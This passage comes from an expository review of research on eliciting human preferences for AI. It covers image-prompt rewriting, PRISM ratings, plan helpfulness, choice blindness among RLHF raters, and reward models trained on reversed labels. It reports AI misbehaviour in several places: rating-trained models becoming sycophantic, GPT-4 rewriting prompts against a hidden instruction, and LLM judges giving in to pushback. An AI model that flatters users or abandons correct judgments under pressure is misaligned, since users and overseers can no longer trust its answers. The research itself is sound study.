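Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the advantage, and better prompts produced the other 49%. People using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and the extra words seem to have been descriptive, because the share of nouns and adjectives hardly changed. The last row suggests that more description helps only if the model can use it.

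The even split is uncertain. The estimated effect of better prompts has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. Better prompts could therefore account for anything from less than a tenth of the advantage to about nine-tenths.

The researchers also propose a formula for the quality of a copy, Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into prompts. If θs is 0.5, two units of effort give a quality of 63% and four units give 86%. They offer the formula only as an illustration, but it rules out drift, because more effort always brings the copy closer. It also fits their results poorly. Suppose more effort is worthwhile only while it raises quality by at least 0.01 per unit. Raising θs from 0.5 to 0.8 then lowers the best amount of effort from 7.8 units to 5.5, but people with the better model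 wrote more.

### When software rewrites the prompt

People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still did better than those using DALL-E 2, but they lost 58% of the newer model's advantage (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The true loss may be larger, because GPT-4 also changed 59% of the comparison group's prompts, though less drastically, despite the researchers' hidden instruction to leave them alone.

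GPT-4 rewrote the prompts without seeing the target picture. Jahani and colleagues found that it often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. Suppose the target shows a woman with a red basket against a plain wall, and the prompt mentions only the woman and the basket. A rewriter might add a busy supermarket behind her, which would make the picture richer but less like the target.

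Details added to a prompt can do harm, even though an image model has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out. They can crowd out what the user asked for. In *PrompTHis*, Guo, Shao and colleagues (2024) found that adding "in monet style" to "a pig in the sky" changed the whole picture, and one of the resulting images had no pig. Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for the user to learn from mistakes. If she changes one word and GPT-4 changes ten others, she can't tell which change made the picture better or worse.

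The harm seems to depend on whether the user wants one particular picture. In a second experiment, added in the published version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) had 1,857 people design logos from short briefs, such as one for a brewery logo with a pine tree, hops and barley. This time, rewriting made no significant difference to the scores. Adapting prompts to the model also mattered little, since replaying the old prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about 93% of its advantage.

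But the logo scores can't show whether rewriting took people away from what they wanted, because there was no target to compare the logos with. Another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compared pairs of logos and judged which suited the brief better. If a user pictured a single bare pine and the rewriter gave her a forest, the score might go up. The researchers also tried human judges, who disagreed so much on some briefs that their ratings were no more consistent than chance.

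### Targets the model can certainly draw

A bad copy doesn't always mean that the words failed. DALL-E may simply have been unable to draw some of the 15 images, which came from stock-image sites. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate these problems by splitting the user's shortfall in two:

best possible − achieved = (best possible − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − achieved).

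Suppose a perfect picture is worth 10 to the user, the best one the model can draw is worth 8, and she ends up with one worth 5. She loses 2 points because of the model's limits and 3 because it is hard to steer.

To measure steering alone, they had each model generate the target itself, so a perfect copy was always possible. They tested ten models, including DALL-E 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, and gave people five attempts at each target. Other people judged the copies and found 60% unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure ranged from 51% to 74% depending on the model.

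Some of that progress may have been luck. A person's best attempt scored 23% higher than their first on average, but anyone who tries several prompts will probably improve on the first by chance. Vafa and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite each person's first prompt without seeing the target or any results. With the same number of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 attempts they achieved 87%. So about half of what looks like learning from feedback could come from trying again. This objection applies less to the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, who tracked the average attempt instead of the best one.

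The results of the blind rewrites are consistent with the finding that GPT-4's rewriting did harm. With the blind rewrites, Vafa and colleagues kept whichever one came closest to the target, while the people using DALL-E 3 got one rewrite per attempt and couldn't refuse it.

Part of the problem comes from the model rather than from people's descriptions. In 54% of cases, judges thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model drew from it, so the model had lost some of the information in the prompt. A model that follows instructions better should lose less, but it won't help people describe things they have no words for.

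Some parts of a scene are much harder to describe than others. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) watched 24 people use Marble, a system that generates three-dimensional environments from text. They could easily ask for a theme or an atmosphere but struggled to specify layout and scale, much as people have words for the features of a face but few for their arrangement. Pyae blames failed corrections mainly on the interface, with its long waits and poor feedback, but a study of one system can't easily separate those problems from the difficulty of describing a space.

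People do better when they can respond by choosing an image, as witnesses do with EvoFIT. In another experiment with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues had some participants write only the first prompt. In each later round, these participants either kept their current image or picked one of two variations on it.

| How people made corrections | Average gain, everyday images | Last image better than first | Average gain, tile patterns | Last image better than first |
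|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Picking random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Picking variations of a trained size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The gains are measured in DreamSim similarity. For the version in the last row, the researchers used reinforcement learning to set how much the variations differed, based on the round and whether the person had just accepted a change. Because the margins of error are wide, only this version clearly beat rewriting on everyday images. Its training also rewarded DreamSim similarity, which gave it a slight advantage in the scoring. Still, real people made the picks, and they made more progress by choosing between variations than by explaining what they wanted.

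These models are all old. The picking experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, and newer models follow long prompts much better, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to them. But users of newer systems have reported some of the same problems. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, had 24 people make posters with ChatGPT, which then used the image models gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. Ten of them called its corrections unpredictable. Some said it changed things they wanted to keep, and others said it ignored specific instructions. This evidence comes from interviews rather than from comparing images with a target.

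### Stuck on the first idea

Outside experiments, people often start without a particular picture in mind. Guo and colleagues interviewed two artists before designing a tool for reviewing past prompts. The artists usually began with no specific idea and changed their prompts as they saw results. They sometimes stopped because they were satisfied, but far more often because they ran out of time or didn't know what to change next.

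The first few pictures can strongly influence such a person. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a street scene to feel "more lively". The model changes the time of day, which seems roughly right, so the user accepts it and never finds out that she would have preferred a few more people in the street. Designers call this fixation. Her feedback may be accurate about every picture she sees, but all of those pictures are close to the first one.

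Wen and colleagues tried to prevent fixation with a system called HAICo, which offers a grid of ideas before it draws anything. In their study, 24 people each had one session with HAICo and one with ChatGPT, and could make several posters in each, on themes such as spending less time on phones. They explored an average of 2.9 ideas with HAICo and 2.0 with ChatGPT, and made about half as many corrections to each idea with HAICo. Judges rated the HAICo posters more original (3.2 out of 5, against 2.4 for the ChatGPT posters) but not significantly more useful.

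This doesn't show that ChatGPT's first picture kept anyone stuck on one idea. People may have stayed with an idea because they liked it, and HAICo supplied many of the extra ideas itself. Two participants felt they had less control with HAICo because they were mostly selecting the system's suggestions. A clearer test would give people with the same aim different first pictures and check whether their final posters still resembled the pictures they started with.

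A comment from one user in Guo and colleagues' study provides some more direct evidence. With a simple list of past attempts, he concentrated on the latest ones and was "unwilling to branch out". Seeing all his pictures laid out by similarity encouraged him to go back and try other directions. Other users in the study often found that their pictures moved further from what they expected after several steps, and they returned to an earlier one. A system that keeps old drafts therefore offers some protection against drift, at least when the user notices it.

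### When the goal changes

In the copying experiments, any movement away from the target is a mistake, but for an artist it may be the purpose of writing prompts. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaBlocks*, describe a designer's early intention as tentative and open to revision, and argue that prompts push people to specify a fixed result too soon. On that view, someone whose final picture differs from her first description may not have lost anything, because she was still working out what she wanted.

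In an example from Guo and colleagues, one artist's picture unexpectedly contained robotic animals, which he liked and asked for in his next prompt. Another time, the words "head" and "shoulder" in a prompt produced a picture with shampoo in it, and he edited the prompt to get rid of it. He was clearly able to reject accidents, so it is more convincing that he kept the animals because he wanted them, which looks like discovery.

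Another of their cases is harder to call a discovery. An artist wanted a picture with exactly one character, but the model kept failing to produce that, so he added more characters to the story. He may have come to prefer the new version. But he accepted it when he couldn't get the original, so his acceptance is weak evidence of which he would have chosen. If he still wanted the single character, the result had drifted from his target, even though his final prompts matched the picture.

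The two cases suggest testing whether the person would still choose the new result if she could have the old one. A better model might now be able to draw the single character, and the artist could then compare the two pictures. A system could ask people to describe their aim before the first draft and later show them early and late drafts in a random order. It would be worth asking again after a few weeks, because the students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster later regretted their choice.

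The test can't settle every case. The first description of an aim includes only what the person could put into words, so a result can depart from the description and still be closer to the target. If the preference formed during the process, the person may have had no earlier target to lose. Someone who never sees the livelier street full of people also can't compare it with the one she accepted.

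The answer also depends on who the picture is for. An artist working for herself can decide that the robotic animals are an improvement, but if a brewery has hired her to draw a pine tree, hops and barley, she needs to ask the brewery whether a change is an improvement.

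## What people say they value in AI responses and what they reward

AI companies can ask users what they want, and many assistants have a settings page for this. But RLHF relies on people's judgments of particular answers. A person's stated preference is what she says matters to her, and the rewarded features are the properties of answers that her ratings favour. A model can't follow both when they differ.

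### Seven sliders and 29,347 answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people said they valued in AI responses and how the same people scored actual responses. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries used sliders to show how far they agreed with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Of these, 1,396 then had about six conversations each with AI models. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, they rated their favourite answer on the attributes named in the earlier statements and said how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

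Those reasons were only weakly correlated with the survey answers. People disagreed about whether an AI should reflect their own values, rating this 54 out of 100 on average, but nearly everyone wanted helpful and factual answers. Both of those averaged about 89, so their ratings showed little difference between people.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, therefore looked at how important each person considered an attribute relative to the other six. They analysed 29,347 answers to opening messages and compared only answers to the same message scored by the same person, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't create a difference. The table shows how much the score changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in a feature, with the model and the other features held constant.

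| Feature of the answer | On the survey? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as good writing | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

Which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of the variation in scores. Adding text measures of the seven surveyed attributes raised this to 22.6%. Adding instead five features that the survey left out, such as length and formatting, raised it to 23.1%. The omitted features were therefore at least as closely tied to the ratings as the surveyed ones, though most of the variation remained unexplained in both cases.

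The longer answers people preferred may have been more complete rather than padded, since the researchers had told the models to stay within 50 words and the median answer had 57. Differences in model quality don't fully explain the preference either. Later in the conversations, when people compared two answers from the same model, they still tended to prefer the longer one, though the link was weaker.

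### One attribute measured three ways

Someone who says she cares about factual answers should reward factual answers more than other people do. To check this, researchers need a way to measure how factual an answer is, and Chen and colleagues tried three measures.

1. The text measure counts numbers and capitalised words (other than those that start a sentence) per 100 words. An answer full of names and dates gets a high score.
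2. The composite combines all twelve text features that they measured. Each feature's weight depends on how well it predicts whether people found an answer factual.
3. The profile ignores the text of the answer. It is the average factuality that other participants saw in answers by the same model.

They then let the weight that a person gives to an attribute depend on her stated priority:

weight = β + γS,

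where S is how far the attribute stands above or below the average of her seven sliders, in standard deviations. Suppose β is 2 and γ is 0.7. An answer that is one standard deviation more factual then gets 2 extra points from someone who gives factuality average importance, and 2.7 from someone who puts it one standard deviation higher. If people's priorities have nothing to do with their ratings, γ is 0. These are the estimates when all three measures compete in one model.

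| Attribute | γ, text measure | γ, composite | γ, profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | −0.36 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.50 |
| Average of all seven attributes | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

With the text measure, people who prioritised factuality seem if anything to have rewarded it slightly less, whereas with the profile they rewarded it more. The figures for factuality alone are uncertain, since the 0.71 has a standard error of 0.34, but the same pattern is clearer in the average over all seven attributes.

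The zero for the text measures could easily come from how the researchers measured the attributes rather than from participants' lack of self-knowledge. An answer with five wrong dates scores higher on the text measure than a correct answer with no dates, and Chen and colleagues found that the measure had almost no connection with how factual people thought an answer was. A participant who knows exactly what she wants and rates accordingly would still appear not to know what she wants. Researchers need to measure the attribute as she perceives it before they can conclude that she lacks self-knowledge.

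The profiles give every answer from a model the same score. The seven profiles were also very similar to each other, because models that people find factual also tend to seem helpful and well written to them, so the match might reflect only general quality. But when the researchers paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 (in a statistical model with profiles only). Stated priorities do seem to predict something specific about which models a person will like, but not much, since a difference of 0.85 points is small when one person's scores for a single message typically spanned 52 points.

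None of the three measures tests whether an answer is true. People judged longer answers to be more factual, so someone who sincerely wants the truth may reward length as a sign of knowledge. The reasons people gave for their choices wouldn't reveal this, because those reasons closely followed their own ratings of the answer on the same attribute and had little to do with its measurable features. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers similarly explained their choices by the stockings themselves, not by their position.

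### People can say what they want about length

The survey had no slider for length, but participants could write comments after each conversation. Chen and colleagues searched the comments for requests for shorter or longer answers and compared those requests with the same person's ratings in other conversations.

People who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight. Someone who asked for them in two of her five other conversations, and never asked for longer ones, would be expected to weight length about 2.5 points lower than someone who made no requests. The link also held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing ratings they had already given. The search for these requests missed roughly four out of five that an independent reader found, so it mainly identified people who asked explicitly.

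Oddly, requests had no detectable link with the ratings in the same conversation. One possible reason is that people who have just chosen the longest answer may find it too long once they have to keep reading.

Part of the mismatch between what people said they valued and how they rated responses came from asking about the wrong things. People can easily say that they want a shorter response, but they had no way to do so with seven sliders that covered broad virtues, whereas they could when commenting on an actual draft.

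### Does knowing the person help predict her choices?

If stated preferences are informative, they should help predict which of two answers a person will score higher. Chen and colleagues started with a model that treats everyone alike, which got 65.8% of pairs right in conversations it wasn't trained on. Adding the sliders did not detectably improve its accuracy. The largest gain from any personal information, including people's written requests, was 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 770. A more flexible model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points, or about one in 90.

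People still differed a good deal in how much weight they gave to length. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. But six conversations are too few to identify them. When the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected many more choices from each person, but from far fewer people. Sixty readers answered a survey about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one from each of 100 pairs of short literary passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy. Models that used the survey answers reached at most about 63%.

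The 75.8% is probably too high, which weakens the case for watching people over asking them. Chung and colleagues tested the model on those ten choices after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best score. If the ten tests were independent, a model that guessed at random would get about 74% this way. Each round continued from the last, so the tests weren't independent and the inflation should be smaller. A simpler model trained on the same reader's choices, whose score wasn't picked as the best of several, got about 62%. The best survey-based model got the same score for readers whose other choices were in its training data.

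The survey also suited the task poorly, because it asked readers how much they value things like rich characters and a gripping plot, which are hard to find in a 150-word passage. Chung and colleagues accept that their questions may have missed what mattered, and add that 60 readers may be too few to learn how readers' stated values relate to their choices.

### Training on ratings

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) returned to the PRISM participants in September 2025 and showed 530 of them what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. It is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half made changes when given the chance, but these were mostly small.

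The participants then talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which. The first was the ordinary version. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and the third, the personal version, on the same ratings with a record of who gave them. The fourth received a written description of the person instead. People scored the pooled version 4.3 points above the ordinary one and the personal version 5.8 points above it, so training on the pooled ratings produced about three-quarters of the personal version's improvement.

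The version with the written description scored 3.6 points below the ordinary one. This is weak evidence against stated preferences. That version also wrote the shortest answers, which explains much of the gap, and some descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues had another AI model score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Training on ratings made the models more specific (by 0.46 points) and more sycophantic, meaning they flattered and agreed too readily (by 0.50). It also made them act more like a friend than a tool (by 0.63). People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after the researchers controlled for length. If those links are causal, the extra specificity raised ratings by about 2.2 points, and the extra flattery and friendliness together raised them by about 1.8.

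Few people would ask for flattery when describing their ideal assistant. But flattering answers received slightly higher ratings, and training on those ratings produced more flattery. The increases were modest, but they came from just one round of training on ratings of short answers. They could build up if the trained model's answers were repeatedly rated and used for further training.

### Plans that people liked and plans that worked

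A rating reflects how an answer looked when the person read it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) also measured how much AI-written plans helped the people who used them. They gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by AI. People picked the plan they thought would help them more, but then received one of the two at random. The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it led to quicker and more accurate answers, after adjusting for each person's skill.

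The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions. With 300 questions in all, neither figure is clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

In one question, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player makes per game, given that she scores 345 points in 15 games and makes four free throws and five two-pointers per game. The first plan works with totals for all 15 games and divides at the end. The second finds her 23 points per game, subtracts the 14 from free throws and two-pointers, and divides the remaining 9 by 3. Most people preferred the first plan, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right on the first try, compared with everyone who used the second.

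Some of the disagreement must be noise, because people carried out each plan only about seven times on average. If one plan leads to a correct answer 80% of the time and the other 70%, the better plan would be ahead on accuracy after seven attempts at each only about 55% of the time. The two would tie about 22% of the time, and the worse plan would be ahead about as often, so even a perfect judge would often seem to be wrong. Random assignment allows a check that doesn't require labelling one plan as better. People were about as quick and accurate with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had picked, so their preferences didn't show which plan suited them personally either.

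The reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested had the same problem. On trivia questions, six of them matched people's choice of plan 60% to 66% of the time, but picked the plan that helped only 51% to 53% of the time. A developer who trained a model on these scores would mostly get plans that look helpful.

People also preferred shorter plans here, whereas the PRISM participants preferred longer answers. Someone who has to carry out every step has a reason to want fewer steps. A developer who concluded from chat ratings that people want longer plans would be wrong about both which plans people prefer and which ones help them.

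### Statement, rating or later benefit

A person's statements, her ratings and what later benefits her are all evidence of what she wanted. When they conflict, it helps to ask which one she would take back if she knew more.

Suppose a person says she wants factual answers but rates a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one. If she learns that the long answer is wrong, she will almost certainly change her rating and still say she wants factual answers. For anything she can't judge just by reading the answer, her stated preference is a better target than her ratings.

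When people read for pleasure, their choices are usually better evidence of their taste than what they say they value. A man says that skilful language matters most to him, but he keeps choosing plainly written thrillers. Pointing this out won't make him enjoy them less, and he may well admit that he was wrong about his taste. Ratings are a noisy record of such choices, though. In PRISM-X, people's scores and their rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 69% of the time. One reader's pleasure may also be the wrong standard for a literary prize, and *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) defines the value of creative work by the verdict of its field, such as editors and juries.

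In the plan study, later benefit is the best available standard for judging what people wanted, because they were trying to answer quickly and correctly and could see whether they had. Most would surely switch plans if they knew the other one worked better. Students' later satisfaction with their posters was a good standard for the same reason.

Judging responses by their later benefit to the person works less well when someone else decides what counts as a benefit. Balepur and colleagues warn that a model trained only on what helps people could become paternalistic, which they compare to making people eat their vegetables. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that people's preferences can go against their own interests, as when they want a humanlike AI despite evidence of harm.

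Flattery is a harder case than factuality or plans. Someone who learns that she scored an answer highly because it agreed with her might lower the score, or she might say she enjoys being agreed with and keep it. If she keeps it, a developer who overrides her needs evidence that the flattery harms her in a way she would care about. PRISM-X can't provide that evidence because its participants spent less than an hour with the models.

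## Raters who defend choices they did not make

A developer who doubts a rating can ask the rater to explain it, but even a sensible reason that fits the response may not show that she meant what she chose. The shoppers gave sensible reasons for their choice of stockings, and in later experiments people gave equally sensible reasons for choices they had never made.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

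People immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The figure rises to at most 26% when it includes swaps they reported later, even after learning about the trick. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Before revealing the trick, the experimenter asked those who had noticed nothing whether they would spot such a swap, and 84% said yes. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

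Independent judges found the explanations for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. Some people mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had picked, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people often make up their reasons for real choices too. The similarity between explanations of real choices and of choices people didn't make doesn't establish this, because a true reason and an invented one can sound equally confident. But because of that similarity, a developer can't tell from a confident explanation whether the rater actually made the choice.

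### Accepting the wrong choice can change the next one

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice. After the first choice, the researchers sometimes swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. Without a swap, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they repeated their original choice only 57% of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, this fell to 44%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than not.

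The 44% may exaggerate the effect, because people probably miss more swaps when they hardly care which face wins, and they would be less consistent about those pairs anyway. The 57% avoids this problem because it covers every swap, noticed or not, and the researchers assigned the swaps at random. They also checked whether people grow to like a face just by looking at it longer. Participants who openly received the rejected face and looked at it for ten seconds repeated their first choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for those who received it as their own choice.

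Political opinions can shift in the same way. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to rate on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 statements. The tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only read these answers aloud to an experimenter, while the other half also explained them. People corrected about half of the altered answers, and tended to miss the ones they had been less sure of. A few minutes later, they answered the questions again. Where they had accepted an altered answer, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side of the scale from the original, and 41% still were after a week. For unaltered answers, the figures were 11% and 12%.

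People moved further towards a false answer when they argued for it. Minutes later, those who had only read the answer aloud had moved about 20 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and those who had explained it had moved about 29. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these findings. This is a problem for feedback loops that ask for reasons, because explaining a wrongly recorded choice may make the person believe it.

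Changes of this kind don't always last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) found that swaps changed participants' ratings of facial attractiveness on the same day. The effect had disappeared about two weeks later, when 25 of the 32 participants rated the faces again.

In the same study, the detection rate depends heavily on what counts as noticing. Participants objected to only 17% of the swaps as they happened, but by the end 75% of participants had reported a problem. Some of those late reports may have been guesses, but others probably came from people who had noticed something odd and carried on.

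### The same trick with AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu tested whether people doing the work of RLHF raters would notice when a response they had rejected was presented as their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected for RLHF. For half of the comparisons, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked why. Four times per person, it showed the response they had rejected. Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

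In one pair, both responses explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The rater picked the one that said the planet Venus shines brightly in the morning sky and that people came to associate it with the Devil. The next page showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The rater praised it as "specific and accurate" and cited the claim about brightness. That response is plainly wrong, and the rater's explanation contains nothing from the response they had picked.

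Wu sorted all 200 explanations by what they referred to.

| What the explanation referred to | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the rater had picked | 69 | 34.5% | Praise for details about Columbus that only this response gave |
| The response on the page | 42 | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only this response contained |
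| Neither in particular | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

Raters clearly defended a choice they hadn't made in only 42 of these explanations. In another 69, they gave a reason that fitted their real choice, probably because they remembered it and barely looked at the new page. These raters missed the swap, but they may have known why they had chosen as they did. The 91% therefore measures how often people didn't object, not how often they invented reasons. The 21% is also inexact, because language models did most of the sorting, and 13 of the explanations that seemed to defend the wrong response were reclassified after a second check.

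Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, so some raters noticed but said nothing at the time. Paid raters have little reason to stop and report what looks like a glitch. Many of the pairs were probably also hard to choose between, since the raters agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

Wu then tested whether AI judges would be harder to fool. Fifteen language models each compared pairs of responses, and Wu calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models corrected the mistake almost every time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. But the models could reread the reasons they had just given. When their first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 52% of the false statements, up from 1.5%, although six models still caught nearly all of them.

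The models did worse when faced with disagreement. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Swapping the response on an explanation page doesn't change any training data. To test the effect of wrong labels, Wu reversed some of the labels at random in 160,800 comparisons from the same dataset, then trained reward models on them.

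The reward margin is the average gap between a reward model's score for the response people chose and its score for the one they rejected. The margin halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33% were wrong for a model with 2 billion. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, changed little. With 30% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 4.5 percentage points.

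It looks as if the usual check misses serious damage. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts much of this pattern even for a perfect reward model. Suppose 73% of raters prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a score gap of 1. If someone reverses a random share s of the labels, the share favouring A becomes

0.73(1 − s) + 0.27s.

When 20% of the labels are reversed, 64% favour A, which fits a score gap of about 0.6. The table compares these predictions with the accuracy Wu's small model lost.

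| Labels reversed | Labels favouring A | Score gap that fits them | Accuracy lost by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.0 | none |
| 10% | 68% | 0.8 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 64% | 0.6 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 59% | 0.4 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

The gap between the two responses' scores shrinks steadily as more labels are wrong, but A stays ahead until half of them are. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a smaller gap mostly means that the reward model's predictions are less confident, as they should be when its labels are unreliable. If all the gaps shrink in proportion, a developer can scale the scores back up.

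Comparisons that change order are a more serious problem, and the drop in accuracy understates how many there are. When 30% of the labels were reversed, the small model ranked about 20% of comparisons differently from the version trained on uncorrupted labels. Accuracy fell by only 4.5 points, so roughly 12% of comparisons must have changed from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right. Some of these differences might appear between any two training runs, though.

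Reversing half of the labels leaves no information in them. Using a reward model trained on these labels to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random. Yet the model's scores for the chosen responses kept rising as the number of candidates grew, so optimising against a flawed reward model can look like progress. Oddly, the model also tended to score longer responses higher, although it could not have learned this from the labels.

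Which labels are wrong also matters. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly eliminated the margin, while reversing the clear ones preserved most of it. The small model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of comparisons when the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23% when the clear pairs were.

Wu's explanation is that reward models learn most from close calls. In training, each label pushes the two responses' scores apart with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. That strength is 0.5 for an evenly matched pair, but only about 0.05 for a pair that the model already scores three points apart in the recorded order. Reversed labels on close pairs therefore teach the model fine distinctions backwards, and few other pairs can correct the error.

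This can't be the whole explanation, because a reversed label on a clear pair pushes in the wrong direction with a strength of 0.95. Reversed labels on clear pairs probably do less harm because these pairs involve broad distinctions, such as between a sensible answer and a rude one, which the model can also learn from many other pairs.

Real raters are also more likely to be unreliable about close pairs. But a rater who can't decide between two responses is closer to guessing, which gets half of the labels right, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group. The experiment therefore exaggerates the harm of indecision.

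### Do real labels get swapped?

These results don't show that a sixth or a third of real labels are wrong. On an ordinary rating platform, the software stores the label when the rater clicks on a response. Nobody then swaps in the other response, and nothing she writes afterwards changes the label. Wu acknowledges that ordinary annotation collects only labels and that many platforms keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot. The 91% measures how often people fail to report a swap, which normally doesn't happen to them, rather than how many labels are wrong.

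Software can still swap preferences by accident. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release. If a similar bug affected human ratings, showing raters their recorded choices and asking for reasons would probably be a poor way to find it.

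The risk is greater in a loop that tells people what they chose earlier. Suppose the system writing the letter of condolence wrongly tells the man that he preferred the more formal draft, and asks what he liked about it. He may well come up with a reason, and the political experiment suggests that he might then want the next draft to be more formal too. Nobody in these studies tested this with a writing assistant. But the system could avoid most of the risk by showing him both drafts again and letting him choose.

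### Checking raters against themselves

Labels can be unreliable even when no one has swapped the rater's choice, and asking the same person again is one way to check. Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the rater who gave one greeting three very different scores, distinguish four kinds of response. Each example below is a pair of scores that one person gave to the same exchange in the PRISM dataset.

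| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A correct answer about geocaching, 89 and 15 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference that depends on what stands out at the time | Cookbook advice for someone who wanted a story about food, 100 and 50 | Ask in a better way |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a badly designed task | A reply that only repeated the user's words, 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
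| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps still unsettled | An AI agreeing with a political statement, 63 and 85 | Train on it |

The researchers sorted 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the sample included only inconsistent ones.

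The sorting also relies on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The geocaching answer may have scored low for a reason they couldn't see, such as a better answer next to it.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for future datasets.

1. Show the rater the same item again later. Large changes suggest a non-attitude.
2. Reword the item without changing its meaning. If the rating changes, the preference was probably constructed.
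3. Show the same two responses in the opposite order, to catch people who choose by position or without much thought.
4. Compare the rater's answers to different items that involve the same value, to see whether she has a coherent position.

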